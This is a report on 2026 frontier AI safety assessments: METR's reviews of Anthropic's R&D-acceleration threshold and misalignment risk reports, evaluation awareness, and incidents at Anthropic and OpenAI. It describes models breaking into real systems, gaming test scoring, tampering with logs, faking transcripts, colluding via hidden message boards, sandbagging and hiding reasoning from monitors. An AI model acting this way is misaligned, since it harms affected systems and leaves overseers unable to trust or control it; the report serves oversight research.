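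In June, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish quickly what the model could not do. The model solved some that no public model had solved before. METR (2026) reported that it could not use these tasks to put an upper limit on the model's ability and would need to develop additional hard ones. It still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misunderstood subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success.

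Harder tasks are expensive to produce. Once models can do tasks that take an expert a day, testers have to write ones that take a week or a month, and then pay experts to attempt them for comparison. A better model may be out by the time the new tasks are ready.

By September METR was relying mainly on the developer's evidence. METR (2026) says its assessment of Mythos 5.1 drew on scores that Anthropic supplied for 212 benchmarks, the company's answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee. METR had ten working days to test the model and ran only a few evaluations of its own. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. An evaluator whose tests have become too easy therefore depends more on the company it is evaluating, at a time when an independent check would be most useful.

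The headline finding of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) was that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and getting harder to measure.

Anthropic's doubling test partly avoids this problem because it measures how fast models are improving, not whether they can do a particular job. But the company still has to measure the improvement with benchmarks, choose an earlier period to compare it with, and determine why progress sped up.

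### Slightly less than two

In August, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into its products. According to Benzinga, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

The private version of the report was less definite. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) writes that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa also reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

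The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5 percent, and nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. Anthropic probably reported its best estimate honestly, but its public statement was misleading because readers could reasonably conclude that the company was safely below the threshold, when Anthropic thought it might be above it.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold", which is evidently the doubling test. Both can be true, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But the warning is useful only if somebody announces it in time, and METR's review came out in November, almost four months after 15 July.

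### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published a broader assessment on the same day. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks, from August to October, studying whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. The team examined the performance of released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It didn't try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

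Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, where a tester can check the answer. It is much less clear how far the gains extend to open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment is worth running.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table uses figures from Brinsa and Lorica to show how much the estimate depends on the method.

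| Method | Recent pace compared with earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from other developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about difficulty. METR said that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The real uncertainty is therefore considerably wider. Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which may make its later progress look more impressive. That could help explain why the estimate is lower when METR includes other companies' models.

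The unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could support the argument that there was a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and no change in the underlying rate. The unreleased models make this hard to believe. Including the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

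### How much of it was due to AI

Anthropic could have sped up for other reasons, such as buying more computers or hiring more people. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. One employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said researchers used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas.

METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone raised it to about 1.7. So it matters whether the threshold requires AI to have caused the whole doubling or only a substantial part of it. The July wording points to the second interpretation.

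Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential details that could help other developers go faster. That reason makes sense if the danger is that AI development is speeding up, since publishing those details could speed it up further. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and they leave the public to trust METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", a phrase Brinsa quotes.

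Even the full evidence might not settle the matter. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of the scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. Mowshowitz would like Congress to obtain the unredacted report, which would at least let someone outside both organisations check whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

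### What a doubling would mean for researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She starts from the fact that progress has two sources, better algorithms and more computing power.

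Anthropic illustrates this with effective computing power. In a normal year, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold, for a ninefold gain. If progress doubles, one year brings two normal years' gains, or 81-fold. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which normally takes three years. Research on algorithms therefore has to go three times as fast.

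Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labour and experiments are equally important, and the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. If the supply of computing power for experiments doesn't change, making discoveries three times as fast takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra estimates that it takes 4 to 9 times as much. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the figure today might be about 10.

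This is close to the average estimate in informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, where staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. The agreement shouldn't count for much. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and its criticisms of the February survey apply even more strongly to polls where people vote with emoji. Cotra also describes the figure of 10 as very uncertain.

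Doubts that researchers have become this much faster are also a reason to doubt that AI has doubled the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered an earlier suggestion that AI had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. Taken literally, this means the company would be equally happy if its technical staff had no AI but could each do four hours' work in every hour, including in meetings. The article called this very unlikely, but suggested that it would prompt a radical change of view if true. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's assessment suggests that this was too low, but some of the estimates in the table are not far above it.

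### Has Anthropic crossed it?

Cotra thinks the threshold has already been crossed. The pace of progress has roughly doubled, and automation is plausibly the main reason, which seems to be what the policy requires for the threshold to be met. According to Cotra, Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. So the company and its critics differ by only a few months on the timing, or perhaps by a few percentage points in their estimates.

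There is a reasonable case that Anthropic hasn't crossed the threshold. METR compared the recent pace with the average over a period that included a slow stretch, but the policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the index rose by an average of 10 points a year in the earlier period, by 13 points a year during its fastest three generations, and by 19 points a year recently. The recent pace is 1.9 times the average but only about 1.5 times the fastest, so METR's estimate could be right and the threshold still some way off. But if AI was already contributing significantly during the earlier period, the right baseline may be slower and the true acceleration greater.

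Anthropic's 2025 policy treated a model as past a threshold unless the company could show otherwise. METR found it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic privately agreed, so the 2025 policy would have required the company to start applying the stronger protections. Under the current policy, the threshold is met if "we determine" that it is, and Anthropic has not said that it has made that determination.

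Anthropic's duty to arrange an outside review and its promise to delay when it has a clear lead can both depend on whether it decides that it has crossed the threshold. METR's access this autumn gave the public some of the benefit of such a review without Anthropic having to make that decision. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing the access, but a reviewer can't make the company delay anything.

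Anthropic's policy mentions that it could be improved by adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds that would trigger milder versions of the same protections. If the company had set one at 1.5 times the old pace, METR's main estimate and its whole confidence interval would have been at or above it, though the estimate of 1.4 would still have left the company room to dispute the crossing. A wrong decision would also do less harm, because the company would be deciding whether to log more of its research or lengthen a waiting period rather than whether to stop.

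## Whether tests can show that a model is aligned

A model that does much of a company's AI research can read its code, run its experiments and help train its successors. In June METR could not find the upper limit of what Claude Mythos 5 could do, so Anthropic can hardly argue that such a model is too weak to cause harm. It has to argue instead that the model is aligned, or at least not misaligned in a way that could lead to a catastrophe. This is the argument from trustworthiness, one of the four kinds of safety argument that Clymer and colleagues describe.

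Trustworthiness is harder to test than ability. Testers can find out whether a model is able to do something by asking it to try, but to find out whether it would do it unasked, they have to see what it does when it has the opportunity. A model that behaves well in a test may have good aims, or it may be behaving well because it has recognised the test, just as a learner driver may keep to the speed limit only because the examiner is watching. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness".

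Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its new model has dangerous hidden aims. A model without such aims passes the alignment tests 95 percent of the time, and a model that has them but can't recognise a test passes 10 percent of the time. If the new model passes, the chance that it has hidden aims falls to about half a percent. But if a model with hidden aims would recognise every test and behave well, it would also pass 95 percent of the time, and the chance would stay at 5 percent however many tests of this kind the new model passed.

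Bad behaviour in an alignment test is easier to interpret than a pass. OpenAI shelved a planned release in September after a model fell short in such tests.

### Asking a model how it would behave

The easiest alignment test to run is a questionnaire. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives an example from a widely cited set of tests. The model has to imagine it is a babysitter and choose between keeping the child safe and exposing the child to something potentially lethal. It is hard to imagine a modern model getting this wrong, whatever its aims.

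Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a model's answers to questionnaires show little about AI agents, which act through software tools. A tester might tell a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and then ask whether it will. An agent in the same position would see a fire safety policy, a folder of files, messages about lunch and a cheerful email about the new version, and nobody would tell it that there was a decision to make. To predict the agent's behaviour from the questionnaire, the tester has to assume that the model would act as it answered, and that its behaviour in a few situations would carry over to many others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case against the first assumption preliminary.

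Giving an agent realistic work avoids much of this problem, provided the agent doesn't recognise the work as a test.

### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic published its first complete argument about misalignment in October 2025, and knew of no comparable document from another frontier developer. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote it as practice for requirements that the company's policy would impose once its models were more capable. They found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. They called it a risk report rather than a safety case because they did not argue that the risk was below a preset level.

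The pilot examined nine routes to catastrophe. For example, a model might deliberately do poor work on safety research, poison the training data of future models, or skew decisions within a government. It also made three general claims about Claude Opus 4:

- It was unreliable on complex tasks, especially those that required more than tens of minutes of work without help.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks.
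- It was unlikely to have dangerous aims that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

Only the claim about stable aims is about alignment. The other two, that the model could not carry out a complicated plot and could not keep one secret, are inability arguments. Much of the reassurance therefore came from the model's weakness and would not last as models improved.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was very low and that none of the nine routes contributed much to it. For the review, METR read the full report and some internal material, sent Anthropic written questions and interviewed key employees. An earlier draft of the review raised 6 significant and 17 minor issues. After both sides made revisions, the final version had 3 significant and 9 minor issues, none serious enough to change the conclusion.

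Models like Opus 4 usually write out their reasoning before they act, and Anthropic argued that a complex deception would leave traces there. METR's main objection was that a model might have a bad aim or notice a test without writing anything down, because these thoughts are simple enough to be "instinctual". On this view, innocent-looking reasoning is good evidence that a model isn't carrying out an elaborate plot, but much weaker evidence about its aims.

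METR also questioned Anthropic's argument that a scheming model would gain little by sandbagging, or pretending to be weak, because staff would then trust it with less important work. METR pointed out that such a model might prefer to mislead researchers about how fast capabilities were growing and wait for a better opportunity.

### Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 put more weight on alignment. It began with expectations based on earlier models and the training process. It then presented the results of an alignment assessment (a set of tests and audits that look for signs of misalignment) and argued that the model could not undermine that assessment.

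METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It mainly disagreed about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. The model might have behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, so there could be more.

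METR said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Months later, Anthropic discovered that an early version of the model had gained unauthorised access to a real company's systems during a test in January. This doesn't contradict METR, which was writing about public use, but it shows that a serious incident involving nearly the same model had gone unnoticed.

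In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. Anthropic said it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep the risk low. By August the rating had risen from "very low" to "low", as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, points out.

### The argument in August 2026

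The misalignment section of the August report covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. It defines misalignment as a property of what a model computes in a particular context. A computation is misaligned if it could affect the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable, or inconsistent with the principles Anthropic has set for its models. A computation can be misaligned even if nobody can observe it, but honest mistakes don't count.

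Anthropic divides misalignment into faults it already knows about, unknown severe misalignment that would appear in many situations, and unknown severe misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each kind,

expected harm = chance that it exists × harm if it exists × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

The total risk is the sum of these three products, plus the risks from routes Anthropic hasn't considered and from people who deliberately misalign a model. Mowshowitz calls the formula an accounting identity, which is true whatever the numbers are, so the accuracy of the total depends entirely on the evidence for each factor. The table summarises that evidence.

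| What Anthropic claims | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities | In tests, they were poor at reasoning without writing it down, keeping things out of their written reasoning, and disguising what they did |
| Expected harm from known faults is low | The faults seem to come from trying too hard to finish a task, and staff have seen no sign of a hidden long-term aim |
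| Unknown severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely | Experience with earlier models, experiments that produced misaligned models on purpose, checks on training, and the alignment assessment |
| Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment in particular contexts is low | Similar evidence, which Anthropic finds less convincing here |
| Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known faults and from misalignment in particular contexts | A model would probably need several attempts, and monitoring would probably catch at least one |
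| Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment across many situations | The same safeguards, if covert abilities are as weak as Anthropic thinks |
| The eight routes considered are sufficient | Anthropic tried to think of others |
| The risk from deliberately planted misalignment is low | Planting it would be difficult, and few people would have a motive |

The claim about misalignment across many situations is fairly convincing, because if a model behaved very badly in a wide range of ordinary situations, its developer or some of its users would probably notice. Mowshowitz accepts the claim, though he doubts some of the arguments for it.

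The weakest part of the argument is probably the claim about misalignment in particular contexts. Mowshowitz points out that such a context could be one where a model is confident that nobody is testing it, or has an unusually good opportunity to gain something. Tests would miss misalignment that appears only outside them, and ordinary use wouldn't reveal the kind that depends on a rare opportunity. Anthropic acknowledges that context-dependent misalignment could be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

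An error about the models' covert abilities would do the most damage, as Anthropic also acknowledges, because many of the other claims depend on those abilities being weak. The absence of suspicious behaviour is reassuring only if the models are bad at hiding it. Mowshowitz thinks the models probably do lack strong covert abilities for now, but notes that the evidence comes from tests, and a model with such abilities might recognise the tests and do badly on purpose. The argument is therefore partly circular, because Anthropic uses its tests to conclude that the models can't deceive it, and relies on that conclusion to trust the tests.

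The dependence also affects how the risk should be calculated. Suppose a developer is 90 percent sure that its model lacks covert abilities. If the developer is right, the chance of severe hidden misalignment is 1 in 1,000, and safeguards would fail to stop a tenth of the harm. If it is wrong, the chance is 5 percent, and safeguards would fail to stop half. On average, the chance of misalignment is 0.59 percent and the share of harm that gets through is 14 percent. Multiplying these averages gives a risk of about 1 in 1,200. But the correct figure is about 1 in 390, found by calculating the risk in each case, weighting it by the probability of that case, and adding the results. Nearly all of the risk comes from the case in which the developer is wrong about covert abilities. Although Anthropic rates its claims in words rather than numbers, the same problem arises when it combines them.

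Anthropic's claims combined imply a very low risk, and the company raised the rating to "low" to allow for uncertainty about the argument. Mowshowitz agrees with that rating but is less satisfied with the list of routes to catastrophe. Showing that a model is unlikely to cause harm in the eight listed ways would be good evidence about other ways only if the eight were a fair sample, but Anthropic chose them and then built defences against them. The definition of misalignment also leads the section to focus on models that cause harm on purpose. Mowshowitz thinks the events at OpenAI that led to the Hugging Face break-in mostly involved incidental harm from models pursuing something else.

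METR published its review of the section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call it "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and say it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarises the result as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

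METR therefore had less information than in 2025, although the models were much stronger and Anthropic itself rated the risk higher. A reviewer who sees only the company's report can find bad reasoning in it but can't easily tell what it leaves out. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future, and Anthropic has since given some METR staff much better access.

### When models recognise the test

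Recent models seem to recognise tests more often. Of the four models Kaplan compared, the newest and strongest, Fable 5.2, showed the most evaluation awareness. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (the technical report published with the model), which Mowshowitz quoted in November, also reported more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated.

Anthropic argues that evaluation awareness only partially undermines its alignment assessment. Mowshowitz replies that it could undermine the assessment quite a bit, and much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. Mowshowitz seems right. A model with good aims behaves much the same whether or not it recognises a test, but a model with bad aims has a reason to behave differently, and its results matter most.

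Signs of awareness are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four tests, all built by the same outside partner, in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, as is normal in such tests. They were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

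Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, which went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public repository that most Python programmers rely on. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, but it had clear evidence that it was not, and its actions were consistent with knowing this. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make the real setting more obvious, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions.

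So what a model writes about being in a test may not match what it does. Testers who count such statements could easily overestimate or underestimate how often it recognises a test. The case also shows that evaluation awareness doesn't always improve behaviour, because a model can use the idea that nothing is real as an excuse to behave badly.

Mowshowitz recounts that Anthropic told Congress that incidents of this kind were best understood as a result of the configuration error and not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later revised this view, and at the end of August its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two alignment faults: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Earlier system cards had described both faults. This counts against the claim that known faults are unlikely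 to do much harm, though a few break-ins during tests are far from a catastrophe.

The incidents seem to have been rare. Anthropic found three in a search of roughly 141,000 test transcripts, or about 1 in 47,000. At that rate, a developer who ran 3,000 similar tests would have a 94 percent chance of seeing no incident. The search missed some transcripts, and the fourth incident turned up among those in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious.

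This is useful evidence that such behaviour is uncommon in Anthropic's records, but weaker evidence that the company would notice a problem quickly. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic did the original search only after the events at OpenAI. Its September assessment also left out a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

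### The criticism from safety engineering

Another objection to Anthropic's argument is that safety cases for AI lack many of the methods used in other industries. Feakins and colleagues add that if none of those methods can be applied to AI, the success of safety cases in other industries is no reason to use them for AI.

Some of their complaints are about how researchers build the arguments. For instance, in the safety case template for cyberattacks by Goemans and colleagues, test results directly support the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of attack, with no step explaining why those results are enough. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes paperwork that confirms a decision the company has already made.

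To make a safety case for alignment that covered a system's whole life, a developer would have to ask before training whether a new design would make the model's reasoning harder to read, or whether the training might reward deception. The case would also have to cover the company's safety culture. Feakins and colleagues object to the idea that arguments about culture matter only for less capable systems, since a company with a powerful and poorly understood model probably needs a good culture more.

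The August report shows why training decisions belong in the argument. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic disclosed that its grading during training had often put pressure on the models' written reasoning. A model that scores higher when its reasoning looks good may learn to write reasoning that looks good, whatever it is actually doing. Anthropic also disclosed that it had directly trained on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Tests at release could not fully make up for these mistakes, because the mistakes may weaken the evidence testers rely on.

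Anthropic could reply that its report already does some of what these critics want. One of the report's supporting claims is that the training processes used were somewhat unlikely to have produced misalignment across many situations, and it also describes a review before staff begin using a model. A more basic reply is that nobody knows in much detail how training gives a model its aims, and better methods of argument wouldn't supply that knowledge.

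Ryan Greenblatt makes nearly the opposite criticism. He thinks that writing safety cases makes people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development. The two sides may not disagree much in practice, since both object to a document that starts from the conclusion and works backwards.

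### What would make the argument stronger

The most useful improvement would be to measure how often assessors catch a misaligned model, much as Kaur recommends for dangerous abilities. One team would train some models to have hidden bad aims and mix them with ordinary ones. Another team would try to identify the misaligned models without knowing how many there were. *Affirmative safety* proposed a version of this with a hundred models. If the assessors caught all 20 misaligned models in such a test, the developer could say with 95 percent confidence that they would catch at least 86 percent of models like those.

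The planted models would have to be hard to catch. Anthropic's February report treats the difficulty of producing subtly misaligned research models as a reason to think such misalignment is unlikely to arise by accident. That difficulty is some evidence, but it also means assessors have had few hard cases to practise on. The team that plants the aims should therefore try to make the models good at recognising tests, and a developer should repeat the exercise with each much more capable generation.

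Evidence from inside the models would help with evaluation awareness. If researchers could identify the internal activity that corresponds to recognising a test, they wouldn't have to rely on what a model writes to tell whether it has recognised one. They could also suppress that activity and see whether the model behaves worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think researchers don't currently understand models' internal workings well enough for a rigorous safety assessment. But even a fairly unreliable method would be useful if it failed for different reasons than behavioural tests do.

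Developers could also rely less on artificial tests. Mowshowitz sees value in having a company's staff use a new model internally for a trial period under proper monitoring, because real work gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested. Monitoring and containment could also limit the harm from a misaligned model, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

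Assessors would also need to guard against a model that has learned to do well on their particular tests. Mowshowitz worries that if a developer knows what it will measure, it is likely to train its models, perhaps unintentionally, to look good on that measure. Claude raised the same concern when Anthropic had it review the August assessment. An outside evaluator could keep some tests secret from the people who train the model and replace them before their contents leaked into the training data.

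Finally, a developer could say before testing which results would change its mind. In 2025 METR complained that the pilot didn't make clear which pieces of evidence would change the conclusion if they turned out differently. Anthropic has since said that much of its argument depends on the model's covert abilities being weak. It could also name the test score at which it would stop relying on that claim, and say what it would then do with the model.

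## What developers did when the danger was plain

The people who designed capability thresholds expected clear evidence of danger to make a developer hold back, and then to persuade its rivals and governments to act. For years nobody could test this expectation, because the evidence was rarely clear. In 2026 the evidence became much clearer for cyberattacks and for AI agents that overstep their instructions.

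### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but offered it only to a small group of partners through a programme called Project Glasswing. Willison (2026) explains in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the company limited access because the model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

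The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, whose software much of the world relies on. Anthropic also published a 244-page account of the model's abilities. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had never before published one for a model it wasn't selling.

Some people suspected that the announcement was a marketing exercise. InfoQ (2026) describes an online discussion in which commenters compared it to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, an early model that the company had also withheld over safety concerns. But the UK's AISI had independent evidence that the model was unusually capable. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network.

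Anthropic never planned to make Mythos Preview generally available, though WaveSpeed quotes Anthropic's "eventual goal" of letting users "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale". By 1 September, less than five months after the announcement, the public could use a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic describes it as the same model as Mythos 5.1 with different safeguards. Only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.1. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, from mythos.one, explains that Fable 5.1 declines high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences, or passes them to one of Anthropic's Opus models.

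The restriction gave defenders a head start, as intended, but the contractors still gained unauthorised access. Anthropic's policy had no capability threshold for cyberattacks. The company held the model back because it judged the danger serious, and the policy would have left it free to decide otherwise.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where researchers share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit security flaws. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that it never intended to release.

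Unpaid investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises them. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used an unauthorised message board.

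According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 agents took part in the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were trying to find out how the scoring program worked. They also found that 7 percent of the transcripts they examined were fake. Developers rely heavily on transcripts to work out what an agent has done, so the fakes are worrying even though the agents' apparent aim was petty.

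OpenAI responded by stopping its most capable models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems, and decided case by case which work could resume. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and delayed its largest planned training run for longer. Smaller training runs soon continued under stricter controls, and work on products didn't stop.

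Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any AI development over safety. But the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". They were also a response to the first signs that another model, Astra, might be critically dangerous.

The incident exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring of its own research, which had covered the work the company considered riskiest but not every training run or test in which a model used tools. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes that the stronger safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in.

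Under the new rules, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

An incident at OpenAI soon tested the rules. In September, monitors detected a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, which summarises the company's own account in *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated and fixed the problem. It now trains models without live internet access and says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job.

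This looks like an improvement, because the monitors caught a much smaller breach and OpenAI stopped work over it. The company's openness improved less steadily. Fortune (2026) reported in September that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had failed to disclose it. By November, OpenAI had a procedure for employees to propose incidents for public disclosure, and its Safety Advisory Group handled disagreements.

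### Releasing a model at the Critical level

OpenAI had strong evidence for giving Astra its highest cyber rating. The model got a perfect score on a test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. While taking it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate assessments led by experts, it also found and exploited unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system.

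OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got access first and that paying customers would follow within days. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to more people working on defence.

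Everyone else got a model with stronger protections. On OpenAI's collection of cyberattack jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training), Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker would also have to get past separate filters and account monitoring, but the refusals clearly aren't enough by themselves.

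OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat what happened in July. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulation where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did.

But Astra is also harder to monitor. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to do badly on purpose, the monitors failed to notice, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI says it takes this trend seriously, and that Astra breaks safety rules less often overall. That may be true, but it is less reassuring if the monitors are missing more violations.

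Customers were keen to use Astra. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that by 11 September OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much of its computing capacity. Holding back a model this popular would cost a company a great deal of money.

In November, OpenAI released another model at the Critical level, GPT-6.2 Astra. On 1 December, AISI reported that both Astra models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network was well protected and had no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in at a median cost of $168. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

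AISI ran the test with the models' safeguards off and nobody defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI still considers the result evidence for the Critical rating. The result confirms that the models are dangerous without safeguards, which OpenAI had already accepted. To show that the releases were a mistake, someone would have to test the models as customers get them.

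### GPT-6.1 Astra

Between those two releases, OpenAI abandoned its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It announced on 28 September that the model had failed to meet its standards. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, writes that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse about going ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

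Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). OpenAI decided to work on making its next models safer instead of repairing this one.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of a model that a company refused to release because of its test results. The model behaved worse than the one already on sale, and that was enough to stop the release. Nobody had to prove that it could cause a catastrophe or that it had crossed a new capability threshold.

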